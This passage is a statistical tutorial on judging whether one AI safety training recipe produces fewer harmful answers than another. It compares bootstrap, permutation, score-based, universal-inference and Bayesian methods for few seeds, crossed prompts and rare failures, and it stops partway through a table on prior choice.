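In *Confidence interval around random effect variances in place of p-value* (Bolker, 2021), a user wanted to judge significance from a confidence interval. The user had noticed that a variance can't be negative, so the interval would have to start at exactly zero for the result to count as non-significant. Bolker recommends using this bootstrap to compute a p-value instead, and asks users to be sure why they want one.

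### When the simulated data contain no seed effect

Setting the seed variance to zero is correct in the second simulation because that is the hypothesis being tested. In a test of the recipe difference, it is an extra assumption that the software may make automatically.

The team whose seed variance was estimated as zero had a gap of 2 points and a standard error of 0.58, a ratio of 3.43. Suppose the team runs 10,000 simulations from its fitted model, changing only the recipe difference to zero. The simulated checkpoints then differ only by noise, and the bootstrap p-value is about 0.0004. This is close to the mixed model's p-value of 0.0006 because both calculations wrongly treat the seed variance as zero.

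Refitting the model without a recipe difference helps in this case. The 2-point gap then counts as variation between runs, which raises the estimated seed standard deviation from zero to 0.91 points and the p-value to about 0.006. But refitting may not help when the gap is smaller. If the gap were 1.3 points and the runs within each recipe were nearly identical, both fits would give a seed variance of zero, and the bootstrap p-value would be about 0.019.

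A better solution is to choose the seed variance and repeat the bootstrap over a range of values. The documentation of a package for the programming language Julia, JuliaStats' *Parametric bootstrap for mixed-effects models*, describes a function that simulates from the fitted values by default but lets the user replace them. For the team's gap of 2 points, the results are:

| Seed SD in the simulation (points) | Bootstrap p-value |
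|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.82 | 0.005 |
| 1.19 | 0.009 |
| 2.1 | 0.013 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 |

The p-value levels off because, as the seed variance grows, the noise becomes negligible next to the seed effect and the ratio of the gap to its standard error follows a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom. The team can report this worst-case p-value of 0.014 without knowing the seed variance. For the gap of 1.3 points, the worst-case p-value is 0.067 instead of 0.019, so the gap is no longer significant at the 5% level. Using the worst case limits the false-positive rate to 5% on average over all data sets, but the rate can still exceed 5% among those where the estimated seed variance is zero, as the earlier comparison of critical values showed.

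A bootstrap interval for the seed variance has the same weakness. If the team simulates with no seed effect and refits the model each time, 97.5% of the estimated seed standard deviations will be below 0.98 points, whereas the exact interval from the chi-squared distribution reached 1.19 points.

### Resampling answers, prompts or checkpoints

The ordinary bootstrap draws new data sets from the observed data with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. It doesn't require a fitted model. In a safety evaluation, the developer must decide whether to resample answers, prompts or checkpoints.

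| What the bootstrap redraws | What stays fixed | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Checkpoints and prompts | 0.65 |
| Prompts, with all their answers | Checkpoints | 0.86 |
| Checkpoints, with all their answers | Prompts | 1.58 |

The figure for prompts uses the variances invented for the first example. Bootstrapping single answers reproduces the pooled test's standard error, and therefore its misleading p-value of 0.000005, however many resamples the developer draws.

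Resampling checkpoints is the right choice for a claim about recipes, but its standard error is below the t-test's 1.83. The bootstrap treats A's four observed runs as the whole population of possible runs. It therefore divides their squared deviations, which add up to 20, by four instead of three, and gets a variance of 5 instead of 6.67. With S seeds per recipe, resampling shrinks the variance by a factor of (S − 1)/S:

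```
standard error = √(5/4 + 5/4) = 1.58 = 1.83 × √(3/4)
```

The middle 95% of the resampled gaps runs from 0 to 6 points, while the t-interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5. If the developer divides the gap by its standard error of 1.58 and calls the result significant when its absolute value exceeds 1.96, two equally safe recipes will produce a false positive about 14% of the time. Multiplying the standard error by √(4/3) and using a critical value of 2.45 corrects the false positive rate, but this is the same as running the t-test.

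*Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) derives the same shrinkage for any data in independent blocks and compares six ways to resample them. Drawing only within blocks, or ignoring the blocks, gives variances that are far too small. Drawing blocks and then observations within each chosen block counts the noise within blocks twice, because a block's average already contains that noise. For the eight checkpoints, this two-stage bootstrap gives a standard error of about 1.71 points. That is closer to 1.83 than 1.58 is, but only because the double counting partly offsets the shrinkage.

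### Crossed prompts and seeds

All the checkpoints answer the same prompts, so the results form a table with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each prompt. Each cell holds one checkpoint's average on one prompt. To generalize over both checkpoints and prompts, a developer could resample rows and columns independently and keep the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet.

For the average of such a table, Owen (2011), in *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data*, sets the true variance beside those from two bootstraps. With S checkpoints of one recipe and P prompts, and both numbers large, they are approximately:

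```
true variance                   σ²_seed/S + σ²_prompt/P + σ²_cell/(SP)
resampling single cells         (σ²_seed + σ²_prompt + σ²_cell)/(SP)
resampling rows and columns     σ²_seed/S + σ²_prompt/P + 3σ²_cell/(SP)
```

Resampling single cells gives a badly wrong variance estimate because it divides the seed variance by the number of cells instead of the number of seeds. Resampling rows and columns estimates the two main variance terms correctly but triples the cell-noise term.

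McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme can fix this completely if its random draws do not depend on the data. The unbiased estimate of the true variance adds a mean square for rows to one for columns and subtracts one for cells, so it is negative in some data sets. A bootstrap variance can never be negative, because it is the variance of resampled averages. McCullagh shows that no formula of the kind that resampling produces can avoid negative values and still converge to the true variance for every combination of variance components. Menzel's *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions* gives a related impossibility result about the distribution of the average, and proposes a bootstrap that adapts to the data and works for any fixed distribution in large samples.

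*The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) shows that resampling rows and columns slightly overestimates the variance in large tables, even if many cells are empty and some rows vary more than others. Its main example uses 100 million Netflix film ratings, in which Sunday ratings averaged 0.02 points higher than Tuesday ratings on a five-point scale. Treating the ratings as independent would have understated the films' contribution to the variance of an average by a factor of about 56,000, because so many ratings concern the same popular films. When Owen resampled customers and films ten times, the difference between Sunday and Tuesday was about eight times its bootstrap standard deviation, which is too large to attribute to chance.

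A safety evaluation has plenty of prompts but few seeds, and the formula for large tables doesn't apply to a table with four rows. For the comparison of A and B on prompts like these, the correct standard error was 1.93 points under the invented variances. A bootstrap that resamples rows within each recipe and prompts across both gives about 1.87, because having only four seeds shrinks the estimate slightly more than the tripled noise inflates it. If seeds had no effect, the correct value would be 0.86 and the bootstrap would give about 1.12. Whether the bootstrap standard error is too small or too large therefore depends on the seed variance, which is hard to estimate from eight checkpoints.

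For evaluations with more than two factors, such as those that also cross wordings and judges, *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) proposes giving every level of every factor a random weight and weighting each observation by the product of its levels' weights. This method is also mildly conservative under suitable conditions, but having only two or three judges is as much of a problem for it as having only four seeds.

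### Why resampling fails at a variance of zero

Many seeds would fix the shrinkage, but not a problem that Andrews (2000) identified in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*. The counterexample, which also appears in Andrews's *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, concerns an average rather than a variance. Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution with variance one and a mean that cannot be negative. The natural estimate of the mean is the sample average, or zero if that average is negative.

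If the true mean is zero, the estimate is zero in half of all samples, so a working bootstrap should give zero in half of its resamples. But the bootstrap draws from the observed data, so the resampled averages centre on the observed average instead of on zero. If the observed average is one standard error above zero, 16% of the resampled estimates are zero, compared with 84% if it is one standard error below. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error, but the observed average is still just as likely to be one standard error away from zero, so the bootstrap proportion does not converge to 50%.

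The same situation arises when the seed variance is zero, because the model replaces negative estimates with zero. Even with thousands of runs, an interval from resampled checkpoints would then depend on whether the observed spread between runs was a little above or below the noise. The parametric bootstrap test for seed variance avoids this because it simulates with the variance set to exactly zero rather than to an estimate. But it doesn't provide an interval, which would also have to be right for every small positive variance. Andrews gives alternatives to the ordinary bootstrap that are correct in large samples.

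### Shuffling the recipe labels

A permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution or require an estimate of the variance. If the two recipes were equivalent, the eight failure rates would be the same whichever four runs were labelled B. The developer can therefore calculate the difference in failure rates between the recipes under every possible labelling and see how unusual the actual difference is.

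There are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight. Seven of them favour B at least as much as the actual labels do:

| Rates labelled B | Average of B | Advantage of B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 8, 9 | 7.25 | 4.5 |
| 5, 7, 8, 10 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 5, 7, 8, 11 | 7.75 | 3.5 |
| 5, 7, 9, 10 | 7.75 | 3.5 |
| 5, 7, 8, 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 5, 7, 9, 11 (actual) | 8 | 3 |
| 5, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 3 |

The one-sided p-value is 7/70, or 0.10. Seven other labellings favour A by at least as much, so the two-sided value is 0.20. Ties explain most of the difference from the t-test. Three labellings in each direction give a difference of exactly 3 points, and counting each as half would lower the two-sided value to 0.157.

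With so few runs, the possible p-values are far apart:

| Seeds per recipe | Labellings | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With three seeds per recipe, a permutation test cannot give a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, however large the gap. With four, the result can be significant only if every run of one recipe fails less often than every run of the other, because the next smallest possible p-value is 0.057. B's third run did worse than two of A's, so the difference was not significant. The team with the zero estimate did meet this condition, and its permutation p-value is 0.029, about fifty times the 0.0006 from its mixed model.

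The null hypothesis is that both recipes produce the same distribution of failure rates, which is stricter than having the same average. The permutation test requires observations to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than being independent draws from the same distribution. Lee and Braun (2012), in *Permutation Tests for Random Effects in Linear Mixed Models*, give the example of a trial comparing a drug with a placebo, where the patients' outcomes are exchangeable if treatment is assigned at random and has no effect.

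Independent training runs satisfy the requirement if they differ only in recipe and seed. If the developer trained all of A's runs on an older version of the code, the requirement fails, because A's results could then differ from B's even when the recipes are equivalent. It also fails if the two recipes have the same average but vary by different amounts between runs, and the test's error rate is then no longer guaranteed. Shuffling the labels of the 8,000 individual answers would be a more serious mistake, because it would repeat the error of the pooled test.

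If A and B share base models, the developer may only swap the two labels within each pair, so four pairs allow 16 labellings. In the earlier paired example, B was better on all four base models, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/16, or 0.125, the smallest possible with four pairs. The paired t-test gave 0.035 because it assumes normally distributed differences and takes into account how consistent the four were. The permutation test needs at least six pairs to reach the two-sided 5% level.

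### Permutation tests for the seed variance

Shuffling can also test whether seeds add variance. If they don't, the averages of A's four checkpoints on one prompt are exchangeable, so the evaluator can shuffle them among the checkpoints, separately for each prompt and each recipe. After every shuffle, the evaluator recalculates the spread between the checkpoints' overall failure rates. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a spread at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling each prompt separately gives enough possible arrangements for a small p-value, even with only eight checkpoints. The five answers in each average have to stay together, because shuffling single answers would also remove each checkpoint's weaknesses on particular prompts and so test two variances at once.

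*The Use of Permutation Tests for Variance Components in Linear Mixed Models* (Samuh, Grilli and colleagues, 2012) compares permutation tests with the alternatives on 2,000 simulated data sets per setting. The "refitted" permutation test in the table refits the mixed model after every shuffle. The researchers' own version removes the fixed effects once and then compares group averages. The table gives power for a group variance of 0.2 and a residual variance of 1.

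| Test | False positives, 10 groups of 5 | False positives, 10 groups of 100 | Power, 10 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 mixture | 3.1% | 2.3% | 31.8% |
| Exact simulation (RLRsim) | 3.6% | 4.7% | 34.8% |
| Parametric bootstrap | 5.0% | 4.9% | 40.0% |
| Permutation, refitted | 4.6% | 4.9% | 39.6% |
| Permutation, group averages | 5.1% | 5.1% | 40.2% |

The mixture's low rates fit the theory for few groups. The exact simulation's 3.6% is odd, because in a balanced design that method should match an F-test, with 5% false positives and about 40% power. The shortfall is too large to be due to chance, so it may come from the software of the time. The bootstrap and both permutation tests kept false positives close to 5% even when the random effects and errors were skewed rather than normal. With 50 groups of 100, the permutation test based on group averages took 0.3 seconds, while the bootstrap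 took 35 and the refitted permutation test took 38.

Other random effects make shuffling harder. If people differ in their overall level, their measurements are not exchangeable, even if they all respond to a condition in the same way. Lee and Braun estimate the covariance under the null hypothesis and transform the residuals so that they are uncorrelated with equal variance. They then shuffle the residuals, transform them back, and refit the model for every shuffle.

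In Lee and Braun's simulations, with 500 data sets per setting, false-positive rates stayed within chance error of 5% with as few as ten people measured five times. Power was low at that size, where the permutation tests detected a random slope with a variance of 0.2, alongside an independent random intercept, 11 to 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the mixture. When they tested an intercept and a slope together in the same small design, the mixture produced 7.0% false positives and the permutation test 5.6%. Drawing new residuals from a normal distribution worked about as well as shuffling the real ones in the setting they tried.

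The choice of method also mattered in their data on 55 leukaemia patients. For one random effect, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.019 and the mixture gave 0.004. Both are significant at the 5% level, but only the mixture result is significant at the 1% level.

### Intervals from the slope of the likelihood

Developers planning further training runs need a range for the seed variance, not just a test of whether it is zero. The range can consist of all the values that a test doesn't reject, provided the test is accurate at each value. Ordinary likelihood-ratio tests are inaccurate close to zero. Ekvall and Bottai show that when the true variance is just above zero, a nominal 95% likelihood-ratio interval can have 97.5% coverage even in huge samples. Using a special critical value at exactly zero doesn't help, because the test is also inaccurate at nearby values.

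The test uses the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood at a candidate value of the variance. At the true value the slope averages zero, so a steep slope is evidence against the candidate. Dividing the slope by its theoretical standard deviation gives a statistic that is close to normal in large samples, whether the variance is zero or positive. The calculation never uses the estimated variance, so it isn't affected when software replaces a negative estimate with zero.

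The eight checkpoints show both the appeal of the method and its limits. Let v be a candidate for the variance between run averages, including the noise of 0.68. The squared score statistic is

```
(40/v − 6)² / 12
```

and the interval keeps every v for which this is at most 3.84. All values above 3.13 qualify, so the seed standard deviation is at least 1.6 points. There is no upper limit, because the statistic approaches 36/12, or 3, as v grows. The exact interval from the chi-squared distribution runs from 1.4 to 5.6. The score interval's true coverage is 95.4%, very close to what it promises, but all its errors are on one side and it can't rule out an absurdly large seed variance. The upper limit becomes finite only with at least eight degrees of freedom, or five seeds per recipe.

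Ekvall and Bottai extend the theory to crossed random effects, where accuracy depends on the factor with the fewest levels. For the restricted likelihood in a balanced crossed design, their error bound applies only when every factor has more than ten levels. In their simulations, coverage was about right for a 40 × 40 table and slightly too low for a 10 × 10 table. Their confidence regions cover all the variance components jointly, so they are hard to use for a question about seeds alone.

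*Score-based confidence intervals for variance-covariance parameters in linear mixed models* (Shedden and Ekvall, 2026) provides a separate interval for each variance. As in tests, the usual restriction that variances can't be negative can distort the interval for one variance by leaving estimates of the others at zero. Shedden and Ekvall therefore let the other variances go negative, as Stringer and Negrea do, and restrict only the variance of interest.

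In simulations with 20 groups of ten observations and a correlated random intercept and slope, their intervals for the covariance had 94.5 to 95.6% coverage. The coverage of score intervals with the usual restriction fell to 45% as the correlation approached one, partly because many of the intervals were empty. In another simulation, designed to be difficult, the coverage of likelihood-ratio intervals dropped from about 93% with three variance components to 65% with seven, although every true variance was above zero. Mixed models for safety evaluations can easily have seven components once they include wordings, judges and their interactions.

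Where the new intervals and likelihood-ratio intervals both had correct coverage, the new ones were typically 48% wider with 20 groups, 16% wider with 40 and 4% wider with 160. Eight checkpoints are far fewer than the 20 groups in the smallest of these designs.

### A likelihood ratio that must exceed 20

Universal inference guarantees its error rate for any sample size, with any number of variances at or near zero. Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2025), in *Universal inference for variance components*, apply it to mixed models. The method splits the data at random into two parts. The first part supplies an estimate of all the parameters. The second part supplies the best estimate that satisfies the null hypothesis. The test then compares how probable the second part of the data is under each estimate:

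```
T = likelihood of part 2 under the estimate from part 1
    / highest likelihood of part 2 under the null hypothesis

reject if T > 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test
```

If the data are dependent, both likelihoods are conditional on the first part.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true. The estimate from part 1 doesn't depend on part 2, so the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true parameters averages one over possible versions of part 2. The denominator of T is at least as large as the likelihood of the true parameters, so T averages at most one. Because T is also positive, it can exceed 20 at most 5% of the time. This proof requires the model to be correct, but it doesn't require a large sample or depend on where the true value lies.

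The guarantee makes the test conservative. Zhang and colleagues increase its power by comparing T with U/α, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the error rate stays below 5%. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from this version had about 97.5% coverage throughout, while the coverage of a score interval with the usual restrictions fell to 88% when the other random effect accounted for nearly all the variance. But because the threshold is random, two analysts can get different answers from the same data, and redrawing U until the result is significant invalidates the guarantee.

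One of their examples is structured much like a small safety evaluation. Three operators each measured ten resistors twice, as three checkpoints might each answer ten prompts twice. The estimated standard deviation between operators was about 7 milliohms. The likelihood interval ran from 3.6 to 21.3, a bootstrap interval from 1.2 to 12.3, and the universal interval from 2.4 to 78.8. Only the universal interval comes with a guarantee, but its upper limit is eleven times the estimate, so it is little help in planning.

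Shedden and Ekvall compared the universal method with their own score method on blood counts from 742 mice, estimating how much of the variation came from four classes of genetic variants. The universal intervals were 1.7 to 3.1 times as wide as the score intervals for four of the five variance components and had no upper limit for the fifth. Only the score interval excluded zero for the contribution of the most common variants. The universal method took about an hour because it averaged over ten random splits, while the score method took 82 seconds. A single split is faster but gives unstable results, with the upper limit for one component ranging from 0.9 to 3.3 depending on the split.

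The developer can also apply the split test to the difference between A and B, with the first two runs of each recipe as one part and the last two as the other. The first part gives averages of 12% and 8%, with a variance of 2.5. Under those values, the other four rates are 0.07 times as probable as under the best-fitting model with no recipe difference. Swapping the two parts gives a ratio of 1.85. The two ratios average 0.96, below the 20 required to reject the hypothesis of no difference.

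## Rare harmful answers: logistic mixed models and Bayesian priors

Suppose a developer compares two recipes that almost never fail. Each recipe has four seeds, and every checkpoint answers the same 60 prompts five times. The numbers of harmful answers, out of 300 per run, are:

| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 1,200 | 0.5% |
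| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1,200 | 0% |

All four failures in A's first run came from one prompt.

The normal model used in the earlier calculations is unsuitable when harmful answers are rare. A t-interval from A's four run averages extends from −0.4% to 1.4%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The same formula gives B an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that B never fails. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large safety audit, similarly lists harmful-compliance rates of 0.00 ± 0.00 for two models on one benchmark and labels them 95% confidence intervals.

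The normal model also assumes that individual answers vary equally around every average. A yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 900 squared percentage points at a rate of 10% but only about 50 at 0.5%. A single residual variance therefore overstates the noise on safe prompts and understates it on the few risky ones.

### The model on the log-odds scale

A logistic mixed model keeps the structure of the earlier equation but applies it to the log-odds of failure:

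```
log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + β·variant + prompt + (variant × prompt)
                     + seed within variant + (seed × prompt)
```

Each answer then fails with probability p, so the equation needs no residual term. As in NIST's models of benchmark accuracy, predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

On this scale β no longer measures a difference in failure rates. Suppose β is −0.69, which means that B has half A's odds of failing on any given prompt. The effect in points depends on how risky the prompt was to begin with:

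| Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |

If a recipe halves the odds of a harmful answer on every prompt, there is no variant × prompt effect in the logistic model, but there is a large one in the normal model.

The odds ratio on each prompt can differ from the odds ratio between average failure rates. Suppose A fails 0.1% of the time on nine prompts in ten and 50% of the time on the tenth, and B halves the odds of failure on every prompt. The average failure rates are then 5.1% for A and 3.4% for B, which gives an odds ratio of 0.65 rather than 0.5. To get the difference of 1.7 percentage points from a fitted model, the developer has to predict both failure rates over the whole distribution of prompts and seeds, average them and subtract. Setting the random effects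 to zero would give the rates for a typical prompt, 0.1% and 0.05%, and miss nearly all the harm.

If β is zero, the two recipes have equal average failure rates only when their random effects have the same variances. A recipe whose random effects vary more can produce more harmful answers overall with the same μ.

### When one variant never fails

B has no failures, so the likelihood keeps rising as β falls, and the maximum likelihood estimate of β is minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation. The software stops at some large negative number and reports a standard error that is even less useful than the estimate.

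Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, illustrate this with 80 observations of starfish attacking coral. Crabs, shrimp or both defended some of the corals. With one atypical observation removed, the maximum-likelihood estimates are infinite, but two standard optimizers stopped at −17.7 and −17.2 for the effect of having both defenders, with standard errors of 10.7 and 10.0. Dividing either estimate by its standard error gives a p-value of about 0.1, so an effect whose maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite looks non-significant.

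A penalty on extreme values makes the estimate finite. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* uses two such penalties for vaccines so effective that some subgroups had no infections. One of them, Firth's method, is equivalent in the simplest comparison to adding half a failure and half a harmless answer to each variant's counts. For A and B it gives β = −2.57, with a 95% interval from −5.45 to 0.31, so B's odds of failure could be anywhere from 0.004 to 1.4 times A's.

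That interval still treats all 2,400 answers as independent. So does an exact test on the six failures, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 because all six came from A. To support a claim about the recipes, the developer can instead shuffle the recipe labels across the eight runs. Five of the 70 possible labellings assign all six failures to A, so the two-sided p-value is 10/70, or 0.14.

### Averaging over the random effects

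Nobody observes the random effects, so the likelihood has to average over their possible values. With only a prompt effect u, it is

```
L = product over prompts of  ∫ [Π p(u)^y · (1 − p(u))^(1 − y)] · φ(u) du
```

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and φ is the normal density of u. For every possible value of u, the formula takes the probability of the five observed answers and weights it by how common that value is. In a normal model the integral has an exact solution, but in a logistic model it does not.

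Software therefore approximates the integral. Adaptive quadrature adds up the function at well-chosen points, and more points make it more accurate. The Laplace approximation replaces the function with a normal curve of the same height and curvature at its peak. According to Sterzinger and Kosmidis, lme4 uses quadrature for one-dimensional random effects and Laplace for anything larger. That includes crossed prompts and seeds, because their joint integral doesn't split up by prompt. Laplace works least well for sparse data. If a prompt has no failures, every sufficiently negative u fits its data well, and the function is too lopsided for a normal curve. A third approach fits a linear mixed model to transformed answers, but its estimates can be badly biased when the random effects vary a lot.

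Even when the integral is computed exactly, the estimated variance is often zero. The evidence that prompts differ comes from prompts that fail repeatedly. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. If the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, 53% of data sets with 60 prompts and five answers each will contain no prompt with more than one failure. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the prompt variance is then zero, or the data contain no failures and provide no information about the variance. *Logistic random effects regression models*, a comparison of statistics packages, reports the same problem in small data sets whose random effects varied little. The program lme4 estimated the variance as zero, and several others returned a tiny value or no standard error.

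### No failures in 300 answers

B's first run gave 300 harmless answers. If the answers are independent and the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This probability falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The rule of three gives a general approximation, with a 95% upper limit of about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures.

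But the 300 answers came from 60 prompts. In the extreme case, a prompt either always fails or never does. The four repeats then add nothing, and the developer has only 60 observations. Solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05 gives a limit of 4.9%. Intermediate cases, again with a beta distribution of failure probabilities, give:

| Correlation between answers to one prompt | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
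| 0.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.9% |

With no failures, the data can't show which row applies. Results from other models suggest that it isn't the first. Wang's accuracy tests imply a correlation of about 0.5. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled GPT-4o mini's answers to 100 harmful prompts. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

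The 1% limit does hold for the average failure rate on these 60 prompts. For a given average, the probability of seeing no failures is highest when every prompt has the same failure rate, so differences between prompts can only make the rule of three more conservative. The looser limits apply to the wider population of similar prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* treats repeated answers as independent trials and acknowledges that correlation would make its uncertainty estimates optimistic. It mentions causes such as shared server state, which could create correlation even for a single prompt.

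Prompts may also resemble each other, which would make even 60 too high a count. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by the similarity of their text and use a Bayesian model to estimate how much each group shares. This reduced the average error on robustness benchmarks by 4 to 73%.

Four seeds give a much looser limit. All four of B's runs were clean, but if each run had probability q of producing a checkpoint that fails such a test, the chance of four clean runs would be (1 − q)^4, which stays above 5% until q reaches 53%. On this evidence alone, up to half of future runs of recipe B could fail.

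### Error bars for small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how reliable the usual intervals are. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating averages of many independent results as normal. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 data sets. They repeated the experiment five times.

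With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller evaluations. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was also below 95%. The Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives a nonzero width when no harmful answers are observed, performed well, as did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 300 answers with none harmful, their upper limits are 1.3% and 1.2%, respectively. These are slightly above the rule of three's limit because both intervals are two-sided.

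An average over all success rates understates the problem for a safe model, because few of the simulated rates were close to zero. With a true failure rate of 1% and 300 independent answers, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. A fifth of all samples have no failures or just one, and their intervals end below 1%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends did not, and for B it would be exactly zero, since every product in its formula is zero. The Bayesian cluster model with its default priors gives an upper limit of about 3% for 60 prompts with five harmless answers each. That figure depends largely on the prior for the correlation within clusters, because data with no harmful answers contain almost no information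 about that correlation.

The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods because the true rates came from the same distribution that the analysis used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with true rates from other distributions. Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal formula.

### Results more variable than binomial sampling

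Failure counts are overdispersed if they vary more than they would if each answer failed independently with the modelled probability. A beta-binomial model allows for this by drawing a separate failure probability for each group of repeated answers from a beta distribution. A small concentration parameter spreads these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a very large one makes the model nearly binomial.

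Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, added one such parameter to a Rasch model, which predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. The resulting beta-binomial model fitted results much better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The agents' ranking hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995). The standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty, however, so a developer could rank two variants correctly and still be far too confident in the ranking.

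*HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same with models that repeatedly search code for known security flaws. The beta-binomial model predicted held-out results better than the binomial one, by 155 units of log predictive density (standard error 21.4). Letting the flaws differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak models did not improve the predictions.

Asking a judge model the same question repeatedly creates similar problems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated how often judge models accept wrong answers and compared the estimates with human labels in 42 settings across two data sets. The binomial interval contained the human-based value in none of them. The beta-binomial interval, which models the correlation between repeated answers, contained it in 19 of 21 settings on one data set, where it was about twelve times as wide, and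 in 12 of 21 on the harder one. Modelling the correlation therefore helped a great deal but did not fully solve the problem.

### A penalty that keeps the variance above zero

A Bayesian prior can address the boundary problem by ruling out a variance of exactly zero. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) does this by adding a penalty to the log-likelihood, which by default is the logarithm of the standard deviation σ. As σ approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the estimate is always positive. Gelman (2011), a coauthor of the paper, describes this as choosing a gamma prior whose density is zero at the boundary.

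Take the team from the earlier section with a 2-point gap, a noise variance of 0.68 and a seed variance estimated as zero. With v = 0.68 + σ², the penalized criterion is

```
ln σ − 3 ln v − 1.30/v
```

It is highest at σ = 0.54 points. The standard error of the gap rises from 0.58 to 0.70 points, and the p-value under a normal approximation rises from 0.0006 to 0.004.

The estimate of 0.54 is not evidence that seeds matter, because when the ordinary estimate is zero, the default penalty moves it about one standard error away from zero whether or not seeds have any effect. The penalized estimate is compatible with the data and distorts the standard error less than an estimate of zero would. But it is still a single value, and the p-value of 0.004 does not account for its uncertainty.

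### Full hierarchical models

A full Bayesian analysis replaces the single value with a distribution. It multiplies a prior for every parameter by the likelihood and averages the conclusions over all plausible variances. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, with software. In its statistical models, test scores vary around an AI model's average for a domain such as coding, and those domain averages vary around the AI model's overall level.

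One worked example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. On DS-1000 (1,000 coding problems), the 95% intervals for the success rate were 34 to 40% for Claude and 47 to 53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ (3,270 reading questions), they were 75 to 78% and 80 to 83%. Ordinary t-tests also favoured GPT-4o on both benchmarks (t = 6.02 and 5.18). Luettgau and colleagues point out that the intervals, unlike the t-values, also show that the gap is smaller on BoolQ.

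The prior had little influence with this much data. A t-value of 6.02 implies a raw gap of about 13 points on DS-1000, and the centres of the hierarchical intervals are also 13 points apart. Neither analysis paired the two models' answers by question, though pairing would probably have added precision.

Another example covers 11,650 attempts at tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. The AI models usually passed a task every time or failed it every time, and a beta-binomial model again predicted the data better than a binomial one. Because the binomial model already had a term for each task's difficulty, the improvement suggests that particular AI models had trouble with particular tasks, which is the variant × prompt effect in the logistic equation.

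*HiBayES* advises treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other, which is risky for safety claims. Suppose A fails 10 times in 1,000 answers and B never fails in 20. A's interval is about 0.5 to 1.8%, and B's is 0 to 13%. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, although B's true failure rate could be ten times A's. A non-inferiority test with a stated margin avoids this problem.

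### How much the prior decides

With only four seeds per recipe, the prior has far more influence. The team with the 2-point gap could base its prior on the standard deviation of 2.1 points that Chang and colleagues measured for post-training seeds. But the models in that study complied with about 53% of requests by the judge's count, while the team's fail on about 9%. The prior should centre on 2.1 points if the seed effect is the same size in points at both rates, but on about 0.7 points if it is the same size in log-odds.

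The table uses both versions. Each prior is a normal distribution for the log of the seed standard deviation, with 95% of its probability within a factor of 2.7 of the median.

| | Same size in log-odds | Same size in points |
|---|---|---|
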